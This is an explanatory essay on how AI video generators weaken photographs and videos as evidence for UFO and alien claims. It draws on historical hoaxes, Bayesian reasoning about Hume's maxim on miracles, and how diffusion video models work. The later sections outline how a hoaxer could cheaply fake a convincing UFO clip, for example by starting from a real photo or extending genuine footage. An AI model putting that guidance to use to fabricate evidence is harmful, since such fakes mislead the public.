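# Deepfakes and the Weight of Visual Evidence for Unusual Events, Including Alien Encounters

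## What a recording must establish to prove an unusual event

A deepfake is an image, video or sound clip that a generative model has made, wholly or in part, and that people can mistake for a genuine recording. Generative models are programs that learn patterns from large collections of media and produce new media on request. They have made photographs and videos weaker evidence for unusual events, including UFO sightings and encounters with aliens. The loss depends mostly on a recording's history. A lone clip from an anonymous account has lost most of the little weight it had, while a recording that investigators can trace to a particular camera on a particular evening has lost much less. Recordings of supposed aliens also had less weight to lose, since no photograph or film had established an alien visit before these models existed.

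Here, a recording means a photograph or video that someone offers as evidence that something happened. Synthetic media are images, video and sound that generative models produce wholly or partly, including obvious cartoons. Deepfakes are realistic synthetic media. The word first meant a video with a swapped face, but it now also covers wholly invented scenes. An unusual event is one that background knowledge makes very improbable, from a rare meteor to an alien landing. A recording is authentic if a camera captured a real scene at the stated time and place and nobody altered the recording to deceive.

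An authentic recording can still mislead. A person may film a balloon in good faith and take it for a spacecraft, and the Pentagon itself holds footage of things it has not identified, some of it among the more than 100 files that the historian Greg Eghigian discusses in an interview with Penn State. Anyone who offers a recording as proof of something strange therefore has three separate matters to settle:

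- Authenticity: did a camera make the recording of a real scene, at the stated time and place?
- Identification: what was in front of the lens?
- Interpretation: does that thing amount to what people claim, such as an alien craft?

Generative models directly affect only a recording's authenticity. No camera filmed a generated clip, so it has no time or place of recording. But if a camera did film a bright disc over a field, the existence of video generators doesn't help determine whether the disc was a hubcap. Identifying the object is as hard as it was in 1950, and so is showing that an unidentified object came from another planet. Even a recording that does well on all three counts should shift belief only so far, depending on how improbable the event was to begin with.

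### Why photographs earned trust

Authenticity matters so much because of how a camera works. Light from the scene passes through the lens and changes the chemicals on a film, or produces electrical charges on a digital sensor that the camera turns into numbers. The photographer's beliefs play no part in that step. A witness who is convinced of having seen a fairy will describe or draw a fairy, but a camera pointed at the same spot records whatever reflected the light. If the scene had been different, the picture would have been different too. The philosopher Charles Peirce called a sign with this kind of physical tie to its object an "index", as a footprint is of a foot.

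Photographers choose the framing, the exposure and the moment, and philosophers still disagree about how much the tie between a photograph and its subject is worth. Ordinary viewers have mostly taken that tie for granted. In 1921 a Yorkshire newspaper, quoted in Stills, responded to its readers' doubts about some photographs of fairies by pointing to the camera, "which, we are told, cannot lie".

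A photograph is causally tied only to the light that reached the camera. The camera records that light whatever the photographer believes, but this doesn't rule out a prop, because a painted paper fairy reflects light as reliably as a live one would. A generated image isn't tied even to the light from a scene. Its pixels come from a prompt and from patterns in the training data. Real photographs helped to form those patterns, but no particular scene caused the image. A generated clip of the sky over a field last night would therefore be the same whatever had happened there.

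### Four disputes from before generative models

People argued over strange images long before deepfake software existed. Madalyn Shaw, an art historian writing for the American Historical Association (2026), compares the saucer in an old photograph to the glitches in an AI image, such as a hand with too many fingers, because both make viewers look for other signs that something is wrong. Shaw calls photographs "pieces of provisional evidence", and the history of the best-known cases supports this.

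In 1917 two cousins in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley, the teenage Elsie Wright and nine-year-old Frances Griffiths, used Elsie's father's camera to take two pictures of themselves with fairies and a gnome as a family joke. Edward Gardner, a follower of the occult movement theosophy, and Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes and a committed spiritualist, accepted the pictures as evidence for supernatural beings. They gave the girls better cameras and in 1920 received three more pictures. Ferguson (2024), in *Power at play in paranormal history*, describes a simple method. Elsie drew the figures for the first four pictures, cut them out and mounted them on pins, and the fifth was a double exposure. She based the figures on illustrations in a children's book that Frances owned, according to the National Science and Media Museum, which holds the cameras and prints.

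Harold Snelling, a photography professional, examined the 1917 Cottingley negatives and thought no village amateur could have the equipment and skill to deceive the best experts in London. The trick needed hardly any photographic skill, because the fake fairies stood in front of the lens. Snelling also retouched the first picture heavily before it appeared in the *Strand Magazine*, so the public saw a clearer fairy than the camera had recorded. Conan Doyle never went there, and neither he nor Gardner watched the girls take a photograph.

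Later technical work was not always better. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Cottingley Fairies*, the sceptic James Randi reported in 1978 that computer enhancement had revealed strings holding up the fairies. In their own account, given in the early 1980s, more than sixty years after the first picture, the women mentioned hatpins but no strings. That account settled how they had made the photographs, though Frances still maintained that she had seen real fairies by the stream, and that they looked little like the drawings.

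The two photographs that Paul Trent took on his farm near McMinnville, Oregon, on 11 May 1950 are a harder case. His wife Evelyn was feeding the rabbits when, by her account, she saw a metallic disc in the sky and called him to bring the camera. The local newspaper printed the pictures four weeks later, and *Life* magazine then published them nationally. Nobody has found any tampering with the negatives, and the dispute is about what was in the air above the farm and when it was there.

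A single lens records the angle an object fills, which is not enough to distinguish a small, near object from a large, distant one. In the first McMinnville photograph, the disc spans about 1.6 degrees. Cousyn, Louange and Quick (2013) calculate in *The McMinnville pictures* that this fits an object 13 centimetres across at 4.6 metres, roughly where some overhead wires ran. It fits equally well an object of nearly 9 metres at 300 metres, or one of 43 metres at 1.5 kilometres.

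William Hartmann, an astronomer who examined the original negatives in the late 1960s for a University of Colorado study under an Air Force contract, tried to settle the distance from the haze. Air scatters light, so a dark object looks paler the farther away it is. If the sky at the horizon has brightness 1, then an object with brightness B₀ at close range will, at distance r, have the apparent brightness

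B = 1 + (B₀ − 1)e^(−βr)

where β stands for the haziness of the air. Hartmann worked out β from a hill at a known distance. The shaded underside of the disc turned out to be so pale that, if the top and bottom were of similar material, the object was about 1.3 kilometres away and tens of metres wide. But Hartmann also noticed that the disc hung beneath the same point of an overhead wire in both pictures, although Trent had moved between them. A model on a thread would do the same.

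*An Investigation of the McMinnville UFO Photographs* (Sheaffer, 1999), first circulated in 1969, gives a more ordinary explanation for the object's pale underside. Robert Sheaffer, a sceptical UFO investigator, photographed a concrete pole through a lens smeared with too little petroleum jelly to visibly blur the print. The top of the pole, which had bright sky behind it, measured 39% brighter than the bottom because light from the sky had spilled into the image of the darker pole. Hartmann's formula, which estimates distance from brightness, would have placed the top of the pole much farther away than its base.

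Sheaffer also looked at the shadows on the Trents' garage. They are so sharp that the light source must have been less than one degree wide, which means it was the sun. Their direction puts the sun in the east, at about 8:20 in the morning. The Trents said they had seen the disc at about 7:30 in the evening under an overcast sky, but the Weather Bureau recorded a clear sky. In December 1969 Hartmann wrote to Sheaffer agreeing with the main points.

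Cousyn and colleagues looked for the thread itself. They averaged the pixels along tilted columns between the disc and the wire, so that a faint line would stand out from the noise, and found a dark line meeting the disc in both pictures, at more than 3 standard deviations in one and more than 2.5 in the other. They regard this as conclusive, but they adjusted the angle and position to get the strongest signal, which makes a chance result more likely, and they worked from scans of prints. They do report that random tests elsewhere on the image gave no false alarms. Their geometric evidence is more persuasive. The gap between the disc and the lower wire was 83.1% of the gap between the disc and the upper wire in the first picture and 82.8% in the second. A distant craft could have kept that ratio only by staying exactly on the camera's line of sight while Trent walked.

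A small hanging model is therefore by far the most likely explanation. But the Trents never confessed, and the case is still disputed. In *The Trent UFO Photos*, Sheaffer complains that the physicist Bruce Maccabee went on defending the photographs. The dispute also shows how easily people overlook the need to interpret what a photograph shows. The UFO researcher Kevin Randle, quoted by Sheaffer on the blog Bad UFOs (2014), saw only two possibilities, a hoax or a craft from another world, but Trent himself believed he had photographed a secret American aircraft.

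In 1995 the London producers Ray Santilli and Gary Shoefield released the "alien autopsy" film, 17 minutes of grainy black-and-white footage in which figures in protective suits cut open a pale, potbellied body, supposedly from a 1947 crash at Roswell, New Mexico. Fox broadcast a special about it three times, once to 11.7 million viewers, according to Time (2016). The producers said they had bought the film from a retired military cameraman but refused to name him, and a private investigator working for the programme could not find him. Several experts later complained that editing had made them sound less sceptical than they were.

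SMU's *The Alien Autopsy Film* notes that the film's promoters claimed Kodak had authenticated the stock from its date codes. But Ripley's *The Alien Autopsy that Fooled the World* reports that, by Santilli's own account, Kodak said only that the film could date from 1927, 1947 or 1967. Even a firm date would have established only when the stock was made, not what was later filmed on it. Critics found stronger evidence in the details of the story and the scene. The canisters were labelled "Department of Defense", a name the US government had not yet adopted in 1947. Live Science's *The Story Behind the 'Alien Autopsy' Hoax* points out that the wounds did not fit an air crash, the supposed surgeons held their scissors wrongly, and the body moved like a dummy.

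By 1996 most observers thought the film was a hoax. In 2006, three days before the release of a comedy film on which both producers had credits, Santilli admitted on British television that they had staged the footage. The camera had recorded a real scene, but it was set up in a London flat in the 1990s, with a body built by the sculptor John Humphreys and brains from a sheep. Santilli still called the film a "restoration" of genuine footage that had decayed, though Snopes notes that he has never produced evidence of the original.

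The Haiti video of August 2007 was not footage of a real scene. Its two YouTube clips seemed to show alien craft gliding over Caribbean beaches at dusk while dogs barked and a woman gasped. Viewers examined the clips frame by frame, and their doubts make a fair list of what careful people check. Nobody could find any press report of the event. The camera wobbled like an amateur's yet followed the craft perfectly overhead, the gasp came seconds too late, and what looked like the same palm tree appeared in both clips. None of this was decisive. *It came from outer space* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) remarks, for example, that any two palm trees on a tropical island look alike.

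The trees did point to Vue 6, a commercial program for making artificial landscapes, and the head of the company behind it agreed that the clip looked as if it had been made with the program. The maker, a professional animator using the name Barzolff, then contacted the reporter through a friend. Barzolff had made both clips alone in 17 hours on a laptop, as research for a film about a UFO hoax that gets out of hand, and a film producer confirmed the story. Barzolff told the reporter that many people would not accept that the clips were a hoax, despite the evidence. The video later passed 19 million views, and Gizmodo's *Why is this the most popular UFO footage on YouTube?* found that many people still seemed to think it was real.

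Inspecting the fairy photographs, the autopsy film and the Haiti clips gave good reason for suspicion, but the full account of how they were made came from their makers. Barzolff, who made the Haiti clips, had a decade of experience in computer graphics and spent 17 hours on them. Someone with a video generator can make similar clips without that training or time.

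## How far one recording should change a belief

While clips like Barzolff's were hard to make, few people made them, and that scarcity gave a convincing recording part of its value. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to work out how much of that value disappears when fakes become cheap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles*, an article on the arguments for and against believing in such events, sets out the rule in terms of odds. For a recording, the rule is:

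posterior odds = prior odds × P(recording if the event happened) / P(recording if it did not)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the recording, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the recording is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so a recording with a ratio of 1 should not change a belief, however spectacular the pictures are.

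The chance of a convincing false recording limits how much any one recording can change the odds that an event happened. If such a recording would turn up in 1 out of every 100 cases where nothing happened, no single recording can multiply the odds by more than 100, because the chance of getting one when the event did happen cannot exceed 1. Better resolution doesn't raise that limit unless it also makes the recording harder to fake.

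The bottom term is the chance that a convincing recording would appear without the event, whether through an honest mistake, a prop or a generated clip. Generators weaken the evidence least where mistakes were already common. Suppose balloons, aircraft and bright planets already give a 1 in 10 chance of a puzzling video of a distant light when nothing strange is in the sky. If generators add another 1 in 100, the bottom term rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. But hardly anyone would mistake a balloon for a landed craft in a sharp, close film, so the bottom term for such a film used to consist almost entirely of elaborate hoaxes. Generators make such hoaxes easy, which can multiply the term many times over.

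### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities for real events. Suppose an event, if it happened, would have a 0.5 chance of producing a convincing recording. If it did not happen, suppose the chance of a false recording that gets past viewers and checking software was once 1 in 10,000 and is now 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio falls from 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000 to 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

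Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and a recording would once have raised them to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If an identical recording now raises them only to 1 to 20, or about 5%, a viewer who would once have been right to believe the claim should now think it very probably false.

| Claim (all figures illustrative) | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio before and after cheap fakes | Belief before | Belief after |
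|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately improbable event | 1 to 1,000 | 5,000, then 50 | 83% | 5% |
| Alien landing | 1 to 1 billion | 5,000, then 50 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Local hailstorm | 1 to 100 | 5,000, then 2,500 | 98% | 96% |

The odds on the alien landing fall by the same factor of 100, but one clip was not enough to make the landing believable even before that. The hailstorm keeps nearly all its credibility because few people would bother to fake one, so the example only doubles its false rate, to 2 in 10,000. If people faked hailstorms as readily as alien landings, and the false rate for hail also rose to 1 in 100, belief in the storm would drop from 98% to 33%.

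Belief therefore drops most for events that are moderately improbable and worth faking. If a clip's likelihood ratio falls from 5,000 to 50, the drop is greatest for a claim with prior odds of 1 to 500 (the square root of 5,000 × 50 is 500). Belief in that claim falls from 91% to 9%. A good clip is no longer enough to persuade a reasonable person of such events, which might include a secret aircraft on a test flight or a rare animal far outside its range.

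### How the clip reached the viewer

A false rate of 1 in 100 makes sense for a particular source, such as a neighbour who claims to have filmed something last night. It makes no sense for a clip that someone came across because it was the most astonishing thing online that week. Let q be the chance that any one upload is a convincing false film of an alien landing, and let N be the number of uploads. If the uploads are independent of one another, the chance that at least one such film exists is

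1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose that q, the chance that a given upload is a convincing false film, is 1 in 10 million. Among 10 million uploads, the chance of at least one such film is about 63%. A billion uploads would include about 100 on average, and the chance of none is negligible. A convincing film is then almost as likely to exist somewhere online if no alien has ever landed as if one has, so the likelihood ratio for its existence is close to 1.

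Audiences unintentionally search out unusual recordings by sharing them. Skeptic's *Where Have All the UFOs, Yeti, Demons, and Ghosts Gone?* cites studies in which unusual or threatening content was more likely to go viral, especially if it had clear visual elements. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume similarly observes that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and that even those who don't believe a marvellous story like to pass it on. He compares this to gossip in country towns, where neighbours start talking of marriage as soon as two young people of similar rank have met twice.

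An investigator can reduce this effect by choosing the sources before seeing the clips. If the investigator picks a street from a map and collects every doorbell recording made there at the stated hour, there are only dozens of files to search, and a convincing clip among them keeps much of its weight as evidence. The collection also includes recordings from cameras that faced the right way and show nothing unusual, which are missing when the only evidence is a viral clip.

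### Hume's maxim and its critics

Hume's remarks on gossip support a larger argument about reports of miracles. He writes that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". We trust witnesses only because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and we have also found that the dead do not come back to life. Someone who hears of a resurrection should therefore consider whether it is less likely that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and reject the less likely one. Hume's maxim is that no testimony establishes a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

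Hume accepted that a sound rule can lead a person to doubt something true. He thought an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost had "reasoned justly", because frost was unlike anything the prince had experienced and he should have needed very strong testimony to change his mind.

The maxim has a simple reading in terms of Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. For a very improbable claim that would almost certainly produce the evidence if it were true, two of the four terms are close to 1 and drop out. The claim then becomes more probable than not only if

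P(event) > P(evidence if the event did not happen)

For a recording, this means that the event must be more probable beforehand than a convincing false recording would be if nothing had happened. Cheap fakes make such a false recording more probable. In the worked example, where a true event produces a recording only half the time, the prior odds needed for an even chance that the event happened rise from 1:5,000 to 1:50.

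The philosopher of science John Earman is the best-known Bayesian critic of this argument. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Earman contends that the maxim is a tautology, because once a witness has testified, saying that the testimony is less likely to be false than the event is to have happened just means that the event is more probable than not. Earman also takes Hume's talk of a "proof" from uniform experience to mean that a miracle has a probability of zero. No evidence could raise that probability, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (Earman, 1993) gives proton decay as a counterexample. Nobody has ever observed it, yet physicists spend years and large budgets looking for it, which would be senseless if its probability were zero. Earman writes that a satisfactory theory must allow that evidence could establish even a UFO landing, while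 giving such events little credibility in most actual cases, and perhaps in all of them.

Earman's other objection is that a low prior probability is not by itself enough reason to reject testimony. It comes from Richard Price, the eighteenth-century minister who arranged the publication of Bayes's essay. If a newspaper reports that ticket 11,423 has won the lottery, readers are right to believe it, even though the prior probability of that result is tiny and much smaller than the chance that the newspaper has made some mistake.

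Peter Millican, a Hume scholar, defends the maxim against the charge of triviality in *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013). He argues that Hume was comparing how often a *kind* of testimony is false, whatever it reports, with how improbable the event is. Millican illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99.9% of the time, for a condition that affects one person in a million. Among a billion people, the test would correctly identify 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition and wrongly flag 999,999 who don't. A person who tests positive therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of being ill. Most people guess a far higher figure, so the maxim is useful as a warning. Millican also rejects the claim that Hume gave miracles a probability of zero, and quotes a letter in which Hume says that proofs vary in strength and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker.

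Millican nevertheless concedes that Hume's version fails for reports like Price's. In 1967 the BBC announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if the BBC got 5% of its announcements wrong, an announcer who made a mistake would be very unlikely to name that horse, that jockey and that fence. Under Millican's revised maxim, testimony can establish a miracle only if the event itself is more probable than a report of that kind, *of that particular event*, would be if the event had not happened.

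The revised maxim suits generated video well. A newspaper that misprints a lottery number could print any of thousands of wrong numbers, so each particular error is rare. A hoaxer with a video generator chooses the scene, and chooses aliens because they attract attention. False recordings are therefore concentrated on the events that people find most marvellous. Price came close to this point when he conceded that improbability damages testimony mainly by tempting people to deceive. This temptation is why the worked example used different rates of false recordings for hailstorms and landings.

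So Hume's critics and defenders agree more about actual cases than their language suggests. Earman, for illustration, gives a religious miracle a probability of 1 in 100 million, and grants that believers prone to self-deception would report one falsely far more often than that. But Bayes' rule doesn't supply these numbers, so someone with a higher prior or more faith in the witness can reach the opposite conclusion without misapplying it. Disputes over a strange recording are usually about these inputs. In *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, another defence of Hume, William Vanderburgh argues that Hume's idea of evidence was never mathematical and belongs to a tradition going back to Roman law. That may be right as history, but it gives no way to estimate how much difference cheaper fakes should make.

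The astronomer Carl Sagan said on the television series *Cosmos* in December 1980 that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He borrowed the phrase from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, according to the essay *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*. Earman calls the idea a platitude and finds it in Peter Annet, an English critic of miracles who wrote in the 1740s that uncommon histories need "more than common proof".

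An extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence is evidence that would be very improbable if the claim were false. A spectacular film of a spacecraft doesn't qualify if anyone can generate one, but a dull radar log might. The book chapter *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* argues that Sagan's demand for such evidence is reasonable for claims known to be highly improbable or contrary to well-supported science, but irrational for claims that are merely amazing or bizarre. Hail seems bizarre to anyone who has never seen it, but it is common enough that an ordinary video should be sufficient evidence of a hailstorm.

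### Billions of cameras and no clear footage

A lack of recordings can also be evidence. If alien craft visited as often as people report them, the argument goes, billions of phone cameras should have produced clear footage by now. The psychiatrist Carl Jung already found the shortage of photographs odd in the 1950s, according to a passage that the American Historical Association reproduces. He had an acquaintance who watched a UFO in Guatemala for an hour in daylight with hundreds of others, camera in hand, and in the excitement forgot to take a picture. More recently, Skeptic argues that people film minor accidents from several angles and share footage of any unusual animal within minutes, but sharp footage of aliens or ghosts is still missing.

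Bayes' rule treats the absence of footage like any other evidence, by comparing its probability if visits happen with its probability if they don't. The answer depends on how often visits happen and how likely a camera is to catch one. The physicist Szydagis (2024) estimated both for crashed craft in *How much time do we have before catastrophic disclosure occurs?* The model scatters crashes at random over the world's land and accounts for population density and how many people carry a smartphone. It counts a crash as filmed if at least one phone owner is within about 150 metres, and repeats the simulation 100,000 times for each set of assumptions.

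If there were one crash a year, conclusive footage should have appeared around 2014, give or take four years, so its absence is hard to explain. At ten crashes a century, the expected year is 2038 or 2049, depending on whether the simulation starts in 2008 or 2024, give or take more than twenty years. Szydagis finds that rates above about 20 crashes a century fit poorly with the lack of footage. The result depends on the assumed distance. With one of the other two radii Szydagis tried, the expected year for yearly crashes was about 2018, close enough to the present to remove the conflict. The model also leaves out darkness, terrain and people's attention.

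A simpler calculation shows how the crash rate matters. If craft crash r times a year and each crash has a chance c of producing clear footage, the chance of T years without any is e^(−rcT). Let c be 1 in 4, a round figure in line with Szydagis's results, and take the 16 years from 2008 to 2024. The chance of no clear footage is then about 2% with one crash a year, 67% with ten a century and 96% with one a century. The lack of footage therefore cuts the odds of yearly crashes about 55-fold but hardly changes the odds of one crash per century. Skeptic's conclusion that there was never anything to record goes too far. Missing footage is strong evidence against frequent visits at close range but weak evidence against rare or distant ones, so the case against those has to rest on their low prior odds.

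Poor images are usually blamed on distance, since phone cameras are designed for nearby subjects and do poorly with an aircraft at 10,000 feet. In *Szydagis' Rebuttal of the "Why no Good UFO Photos" Argument*, a thread on the sceptical forum Metabunk, FatPhil asks how today's unexplained images differ from older ones of a kind that modern cameras would show to be mundane. Other forum members describe a "low information zone" for every camera, the range at which it can detect an object but not resolve it. As cameras improve, objects that used to be blurs turn out to be balloons or birds, while blurs from farther away replace them. Blurry UFO footage would therefore keep appearing whether or not any craft existed, so it is poor evidence either way.

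In an essay quoted in the thread, Szydagis suggested that some of these objects may be naturally fuzzy, perhaps because they are clouds of ionised gas. Others suppose that aliens know how to avoid cameras. Either idea explains the lack of clear footage. But if real craft almost never produce it, the numerator of the likelihood ratio for a clear film is close to zero, so anyone who holds either view can't also offer a clear film as proof.

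Sceptics can no longer simply argue that there is no sharp, close footage of aliens, because anyone can make some with a video generator. They now have to argue that none of it traces back to a camera at a real scene. Szydagis allows for this by predicting when footage will appear that survives strict checks for AI fakery. Szydagis also suggests that a hoax would be less likely if the witness walked around the wreck and the video showed lettered signs and human fingers. That advice drew on a 2023 article about image generators that struggled with text and counting, faults that newer models have largely overcome.

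The lack of accepted crash footage from the 2010s is still as strong a piece of evidence as it was, because a real film from those years would have competed with far fewer fakes. A lack of footage from now on will be weaker evidence, because many viewers would dismiss even a real phone film of a crash as a fake, and it might never be accepted. If such doubts halve c, the chance that a crash yields accepted footage, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 8, another 16 years without any would cut the odds on yearly crashes only about 7-fold, instead of 55-fold. Szydagis expects that a film from a single phone might persuade the public but not most academics, who would want pieces of the craft to test for unknown alloys or for isotope ratios that don't occur in our solar system.

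## How generators make footage of things that never happened

A real film of a crashed craft would now circulate alongside generated clips, and the cost of making those clips depends on how the software works. A video generator starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they form a video that fits a written description, or prompt, rather than stitching together old footage. MAGI-2 Preview, which the Beijing company Sand.ai released in August 2026, is a good example because anyone can download the model, and its documentation, *MAGI-2 Preview*, lists every component.

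### From noise to footage

Raw video contains too much data to work on directly. Ten seconds at 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) and 25 frames a second take about 1.6 billion numbers, because each pixel in each of the 250 frames needs a value for red, green and blue. Engineers therefore first train two networks together, an encoder that compresses a clip into a much smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the clip from that grid. Neighbouring pixels and frames are mostly alike, so the rebuilt clip can look almost the same as the original. In MAGI-2 Preview, each position in the grid covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a frame of 512 by 896 pixels shrinks from 458,752 pixels to 1,792 positions. Each position holds a few dozen numbers, and several consecutive frames share one grid.

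The main network then learns to remove noise. Its training material consists of compressed clips with captions. For each clip, the training program mixes in a random amount of random noise. In a common version of the method, flow matching, the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

where x is the compressed clip, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and has to predict the difference v = ε − x. Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the network receives 0.2. The correct v is −1.2, and subtracting half of that from 0.2 gives back 0.8.

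The network can't recover the clip exactly, because many clips could have produced the same noisy grid. Its best prediction is an average over all the clips that fit both the noise and the caption. To predict well, it has to learn patterns in real footage, such as where horizons usually sit and how a handheld camera sways.

To make a new clip, the software starts at t = 1 with noise alone. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the main network uses along with the noisy grid. The network predicts v, the software moves the grid a small step Δ, and the process repeats until t reaches 0:

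x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · v(x_t, t, prompt)

The early steps settle the broad layout, perhaps a dark field with a bright shape above it, and the later steps fill in the detail. Each step has to fit what the previous steps settled, so the result looks like one scene rather than an average of many. Different starting noise gives a different clip for the same prompt, so a hoaxer can make twenty versions and post the best one. The hoaxer doesn't need to write well either, because MAGI-2 Preview comes with instructions that let a language model expand a short request into the kind of long, structured caption that Sand.ai trained the generator on.

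MAGI-2 Preview does this first at 512 by 896 pixels. A second network, the refiner, raises the resolution to 1,088 by 1,920, and the decoder turns the finished grid into frames. The refiner has no additional information about the scene, so it adds the kind of detail that sharper footage usually has.

Sound was one of the weak points of the Haiti clips, in which the woman's gasp came seconds too late. Newer generators produce sound and picture together. In *MAGI-2* (2026), its announcement of the full-size model, Sand.ai explains that the network handles text, video and audio in a single sequence, so movement and sound develop together. A separate decoder then turns the audio part into a soundtrack. A dog can bark as the craft passes overhead without anyone editing the two together.

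### Starting from a real photograph

A model given only a prompt generates a field that does not exist, and local people may notice. Image-to-video generation avoids this problem because the user also supplies a still picture, which the model uses as the first frame before generating the rest. If the picture is a photograph of a real street, the houses and lamp posts in the opening frame are real too. A match between the clip and a map therefore shows only that the maker had a photograph of the street.

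Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made some of the fakes in *DF26*, a collection of real and generated clips for testing detection software, by giving three open models the first frame of a real video of a person speaking and having them generate the rest. The method also works for outdoor scenes. In *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes a clip that MAGI-2 made from one screenshot of Vice City, the fictional setting of a *Grand Theft Auto* game. A vintage car drives through traffic while the camera follows it round corners, and the outlet thought the clip could almost pass for a recording of the game.

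Generators can also start from genuine video. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes a feature that continues an existing video. A person could film ten seconds of sky from a back garden and use the feature to add a disc in the eleventh. The first ten seconds would pass any check of place, weather and time of day because they are real. MAGI-2 can also edit existing footage, and it accepts up to 20 pictures, videos and sound clips as references for a single request, so a hoaxer could supply several photographs of the same farm.

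### Why strange events are easy to fake

UFO clips are usually short, and many are dark, shaky and distant, all of which makes them easier to fake. A craft 9 metres wide and 1.5 kilometres away spans about a third of a degree. In a phone video 1,920 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, that craft is about nine pixels across, so the generator has to produce only a small smudge. Darkness hides missing detail, and small jumps in the picture are less noticeable because viewers expect a frightened person's camera to shake.

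Viewers notice a sixth finger at once because they have seen thousands of hands. But nobody knows what a real alien craft would look like, so viewers can't tell whether a generated saucer has the wrong number of windows.

This advantage applies only to the object itself. In *How AI Is Fueling UFO Misinformation Online*, written for the fact-checking site Misbar, Hillis (2025) lists visible faults in several viral clips. In one, which supposedly showed a crash in France, a man had no eyes, a police officer stood half behind a fence and half in front of it, and a phone turned into a piece of paper from one frame to the next. In another, from Arizona, the shadows on the craft did not match the men inspecting it. All of these faults involve people, their belongings or their shadows, and Hillis lists none in the design of the craft. A hoaxer who shows only lights in an empty sky avoids most of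 them.

Sharp, close fakes, which do the most damage to the evidence, are harder to make well. The remaining difficulties come from the way that generators represent a scene. A typical model stores compressed frames, with no list of the objects in the scene and no map of where they stand, so three kinds of error persist:

- **Object permanence.** A thing that passes behind a tree should come out the other side unchanged. The model has to produce it again from the earlier frames, and it may return with a different shape or not at all. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), simple forms of object permanence emerged in the company's original Sora model of February 2024 when it used more computing power in training.
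- **Physics.** The model learns how moving things usually look, and doesn't calculate weights or forces. It is likely to do better with common movements than with rare ones, such as a heavy disc settling into wet soil.
- **Continuity.** Small changes can add up over a long shot until a building or a face is noticeably different.

The faults that Hillis found date from around the end of 2024, and generators have improved a great deal since. 智东西 asked MAGI-2 for a 30-second story about an astronaut on a video call with a daughter on Earth. The astronaut's suit and arm patch stayed the same throughout, no limbs broke or jumped, and a photograph clipped beside the screen was still there after several changes of framing. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) quotes Google's more modest promise of "less visual drift or morphing" in its newest model, which implies that some remains.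 *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a reviewer who found MAGI-2 less reliable than its rivals on precise camera movements and sound. The reviewer's test clip also contained a character that the prompt had not mentioned.

A user can extend a clip beyond 30 seconds by generating more pieces, but each new piece starts from generated frames, so errors can carry over. Ten unbroken minutes in which a witness walks round a landed craft, past trees and parked cars, would still be much harder to generate than ten seconds of the same scene. Hoaxers can avoid the problem by posting only ten seconds. Real witnesses often post short clips too, so a short clip is not suspicious in itself.

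### What a clip costs in late 2026

Video generators that produce sound are now ordinary consumer products. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that clips of 15 to 30 seconds with built-in sound have become standard. Google's new model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds. Google charged about $0.10 per second of 720p video for the previous version, and in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced a 30% price cut. MAGI-2 costs $0.08 per second at the higher resolution of 1080p, according to Faisal. 智东西 puts that at about a tenth of the price of Seedance 2.5, a rival model from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

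| Generator | Longest clip in one pass | Resolution | Price | Can users download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-2 (November 2026) | 30 seconds | 1080p | $0.08 per second | Promised, with no date |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (November 2026) | 15 seconds | 720p at this price | About $0.07 per second | No |
| MAGI-2 Preview (August 2026) | 10 seconds | 1080p | Free, but needs eight data-centre graphics processors | Yes |

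At Google's price, a ten-second clip costs about 70 cents. If one attempt in ten looks real enough to post, a hoaxer who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one usable clip, for about $15. The true rate may well be higher, since viewers in the DF26 study failed to recognize nearly half of the generated clips as fake. Some people pay nothing, because Google's free video editor, Google Vids, can also generate 15-second clips.

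People can also download open models and run them on rented hardware, paying for computing time instead. Shykula and colleagues used an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre processor, and report about 33 minutes per clip for Alibaba's Wan 2.2, 12 minutes for Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 3 minutes for a streamlined version of Lightricks' LTX 2.3. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, a clip costs between 15 cents and $1.65. All three models predate MAGI-2 by at least eight months. Viewers in the November ranking placed an open model among the top three.

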